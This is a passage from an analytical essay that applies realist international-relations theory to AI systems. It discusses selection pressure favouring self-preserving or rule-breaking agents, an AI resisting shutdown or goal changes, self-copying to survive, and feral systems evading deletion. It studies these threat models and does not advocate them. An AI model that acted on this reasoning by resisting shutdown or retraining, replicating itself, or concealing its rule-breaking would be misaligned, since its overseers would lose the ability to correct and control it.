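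The argument doesn't require the agent to want power or even to have a goal. Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever is going on inside it. He says that when an AI system takes over a task and leaves a person without a job, this is often selfish behaviour without any intent. In lecture slides on the same argument, he contrasts the usual idea of a dangerous agent, a paperclip maximiser, with his own, a fitness maximiser, which behaves as though it were trying to spread.

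The two questions that cause trouble for Waltz also apply to Hendrycks. AI systems easily have enough turnover for selection to work, since companies replace them all the time and even a dominant product can be discontinued. Hendrycks's example is Internet Explorer, which reached its final version in 2022 despite the advantages of Microsoft's monopoly. Selection is therefore much stronger among AI systems than among states.

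It is hard to say whether selection favours self-preservation in AI systems, because people choose which systems survive. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, but many breeds are meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Similarly, OpenAI decided what to build after GPT-4, which did not produce its successor by competing in the wild and copying itself. If customers want obedient systems, the market should favour obedience.

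Competition need not erode safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines with a poor safety record. Security failures that came to light after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. This pressure may work less well for AI, because a plane crash is hard to hide, while an AI agent that breaks a rule to please its user may leave no obvious evidence.

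How much this matters depends on how often somebody notices. Suppose rule-breaking agents gain 2 per cent more users in each generation than honest ones, and that getting caught, with probability $d$, costs them 50 per cent. Their average growth relative to honest agents is

$$1 + 0.02 - 0.5d$$

These agents die out if people catch them more than 4 per cent of the time. If people catch them 1 per cent of the time, they gain 1.5 per cent per generation, and agents that start with 1 per cent of the market will have half of it after about 309 generations. That would take about a century with three new releases a year, or thirteen days if the agents copied and modified themselves every hour.

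The figures are invented, but they help show where the two sides disagree. Hendrycks expects millions or even billions of AI generations to pass in a human lifetime, which assumes that people no longer approve each one. Boudry and Friederich assume that people still do, but they agree with him that systems that competed for survival and reproduced without supervision would be a grave danger.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make much the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. But Müller and his colleagues doubt that breeding is safe. Farmers select cattle for milk, which doesn't help cattle outwit them, whereas AI developers select for intelligence. Anyone can also copy and modify an openly released model, and some users will select for the ability to evade filters or carry out attacks.

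Boudry replies that selection by many people is still selective breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes bred many kinds of dog, so a variety of users should make AI systems less likely to converge on one selfish type. He also argues that greater intelligence need not make a system harder to control, since chess programs have long been far stronger than any grandmaster and are no harder to control.

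Boudry is right that variety among users is different from blind selection, but chess programs are a weak comparison for agents that can hold money, write code and run for weeks. Self-preserving systems can also spread without anyone wanting them. If some users forget about agents they left running, the agents that are hardest to shut down will gradually make up a larger share of those still running.

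Both sides expect that feral AI systems, meaning ones that reproduce without human control, would be hard to eliminate. Imperfect attempts to delete them would favour the ones best at hiding, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. That comparison is somewhat reassuring, but a capable feral system, unlike most viruses, could work out why the last defence succeeded.

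The argument over selection therefore depends on who controls copying. Müller and his colleagues want that control to be centralised, absolute and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which publicised their work. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, reply that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around the model as well as the model itself. For now, market selection seems more likely to weaken the prediction of conflict than to strengthen it, but selection among systems that copied themselves would be more likely to strengthen it.

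### What survives

A state has only one territory and one government, and it may lose either of them, or its independence, after a defeat in war. Realists therefore rarely have to explain what they mean by survival. An AI system can run as many copies, pause for a month and resume, or exchange parts with another system, so its survival is harder to define.

An AI system can make its survival much more likely by copying itself. Suppose each copy independently has a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed this year. With ten copies, the chance that at least one survives is 99.9 per cent. A system that can protect itself this way has less reason than Mearsheimer's states to care about its lead over rivals. But it still needs computers to hold the copies, and the owners of those computers may object.

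Having copies doesn't protect a system from retraining, since a developer can update all of them. Bostrom suggests that for advanced software it may make more sense to identify an agent by its final values than by its body, memories or abilities. A population of such agents might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. Keeping its goals would then be a key part of an agent's survival, so it might accept the deletion of any one copy but resist a change to the goals all copies share.

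Overthrowing a state's government is similar to changing an AI system's goals. Fazal counts an occupation that topples a government as the death of a state, even when the borders stay the same. But developers routinely change their models' goals, while governments seldom overthrow each other. If Bostrom is right that a rational agent will usually try to keep its goals, an AI system could see an ordinary software update much as a government sees an invasion, although some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals.

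Being paused is safer for an AI system than being deleted, but only if somebody restarts it. The chess robot could expect 9,990 wins if it let itself be switched off for the night and 3,000 if it fought, assuming the roboticist would certainly switch it back on. If she might not, the robot should cooperate only if the chance of a restart is above about 30 per cent. A long pause carries a further risk, because a system's rivals may improve during a year switched off and leave it weaker when it restarts. A promise to restart a system therefore faces the same commitment problem as a treaty between states.

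States can merge too. *What's the Difference?* (2022) quotes Fazal's observation that voluntary unions, such as those of Germany and Yemen, and voluntary break-ups, such as those of the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia, now far outnumber violent deaths of states. Merging may be easier for software. Two systems that expected to fight over a factory could replace themselves with one that valued both of their products. Unlike a treaty, this would leave no second party that might later want to break the agreement.

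This makes war among AI systems less likely, but it could make them more formidable opponents for people. Rival states often fail to stop an aggressor because each leaves the burden to the others. A thousand copies of an AI system that cared only about the same outcome would not mind which of them bore it. They would be a single unit, and a realist who treated them as a thousand rivals would expect them to check one another even though they had no reason to.

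Copies of an AI system don't always share an interest, however. They do if their goal is about the world. But if each copy's goal is about itself, such as maximising its own score, the copies have different goals and might compete for the same computers.

### One actor, one goal

The people and institutions within a state want different things, though realists write as though the state itself had goals. What France does, for example, results from disagreements among its president, general staff, ministries and millions of voters. Hendrycks makes the same point about organisations in general, since a bureaucracy may pursue something other than its official objective. He expects AI systems made of parts with different goals to have similar trouble.

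Treating a state as a single actor does less harm to realism than one might expect, because the theory is about states in danger, and danger brings the parts of a government closer to agreement. A finance ministry may oppose seizing a mountain pass because of the cost, and a foreign ministry may prefer a treaty, but both are more likely to agree with the army once enemy troops are marching towards the pass.

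The AI argument makes a matching assumption about single agents. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, challenged it in 2026, writing that predictions of doom from power-seeking assume that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a clean, calculating way. He said Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex. He also thinks that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often tidy arguments about these systems turn out to be wrong. He still considers power-seeking dangerous, and he offers what he regards as a more moderate and robust account of how it could arise.

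One critic replied that Amodei had drawn the wrong lesson from today's models. The critic argued that instrumental convergence already explains a good deal about markets, biology and computer security, and that present AI systems don't show it only because they are not very powerful. In the critic's view, a system that never developed power-seeking would be too weak to do what people want from it, and even if somebody built a powerful system without power-seeking, somebody else could more easily build a stronger one that had it.

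A defender of Amodei answered with the example of a programming agent. Such an agent might understand that taking over the world would raise the chance of finishing its program. But training has shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code gets written, so it does not act on that understanding. Similarly, people often accept that a scheme for getting rich is sound without wanting to carry it out.

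Boudry similarly objects in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about the link between thinking and motivation. The office tests give some support to both sides. Stressing the importance of success did not affect the models, which is odd if they care about success above all. Blocking the official route did affect them, as one would expect of agents that look for means to an end.

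The programming example is a good answer to the claim that useful systems must seek power, at least for short, familiar tasks. It is less convincing for a task such as running a company for five years, where nobody can train in advance every response the job will need. The claim about a stronger rival system is also harder to dismiss. The claim is that competition will favour developers who build single-minded agents, so it depends on Hendrycks's argument about selection rather than on the psychology of any particular model.

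For now, Amodei's doubt weakens the prediction that AI systems will converge on power. It does much less to weaken the realist prediction of conflict, because a system made of competing tendencies is harder for others to predict. A rival that can't tell which tendency will prevail has more reason to prepare for the worst one.

### What autonomy would change

The difference that could disappear fastest is that AI systems, unlike states, are subject to an authority that can enforce rules on them. An AI system that could pay for its own computers and evade removal would be in much the same position as a state, and many such systems would be under anarchy with one another as well as with people. Regaining control might be difficult because attempts at removal would leave behind the systems best at evading it, as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. Military systems could reach a similar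 position while still under their owners' control, because the states that own them are themselves under anarchy.

Humans would gradually lose their say over AI systems' goals if the systems began to design their successors. Hendrycks expects the systems least constrained by their original programmers to improve fastest and drift furthest from what those programmers intended. Boudry and Friederich doubt that this would be evolution in his sense, because a highly intelligent system would plan its successors rather than submit to a blind process. Even if they are right, such a system would presumably give its successors its own goals, as Bostrom predicts, and developers would lose the power to revise those goals.

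Customers would stop selecting AI systems at about the same point, since a system that makes its own copies doesn't need anyone to buy it. It is less certain whether such systems would also become more single-minded. Omohundro expects they would, but Bostrom is less sure.

AI systems would still descend from something people made, and the system of states has no such ancestor. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs differ from wolves because they keep many traits that breeders gave their ancestors, and that AI systems could likewise go feral but could never be wild in this sense. Those inherited traits might fade much faster in AI systems, because dogs have only a few generations in a decade and self-copying software could have thousands in a week.

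Copying is the one difference between states and AI systems that could only grow if the systems became autonomous. The owner of a dependent system decides how many copies of it exist, while an independent system could make as many as it could find computers to run. A state can't copy itself, because it can't duplicate its land or its people.
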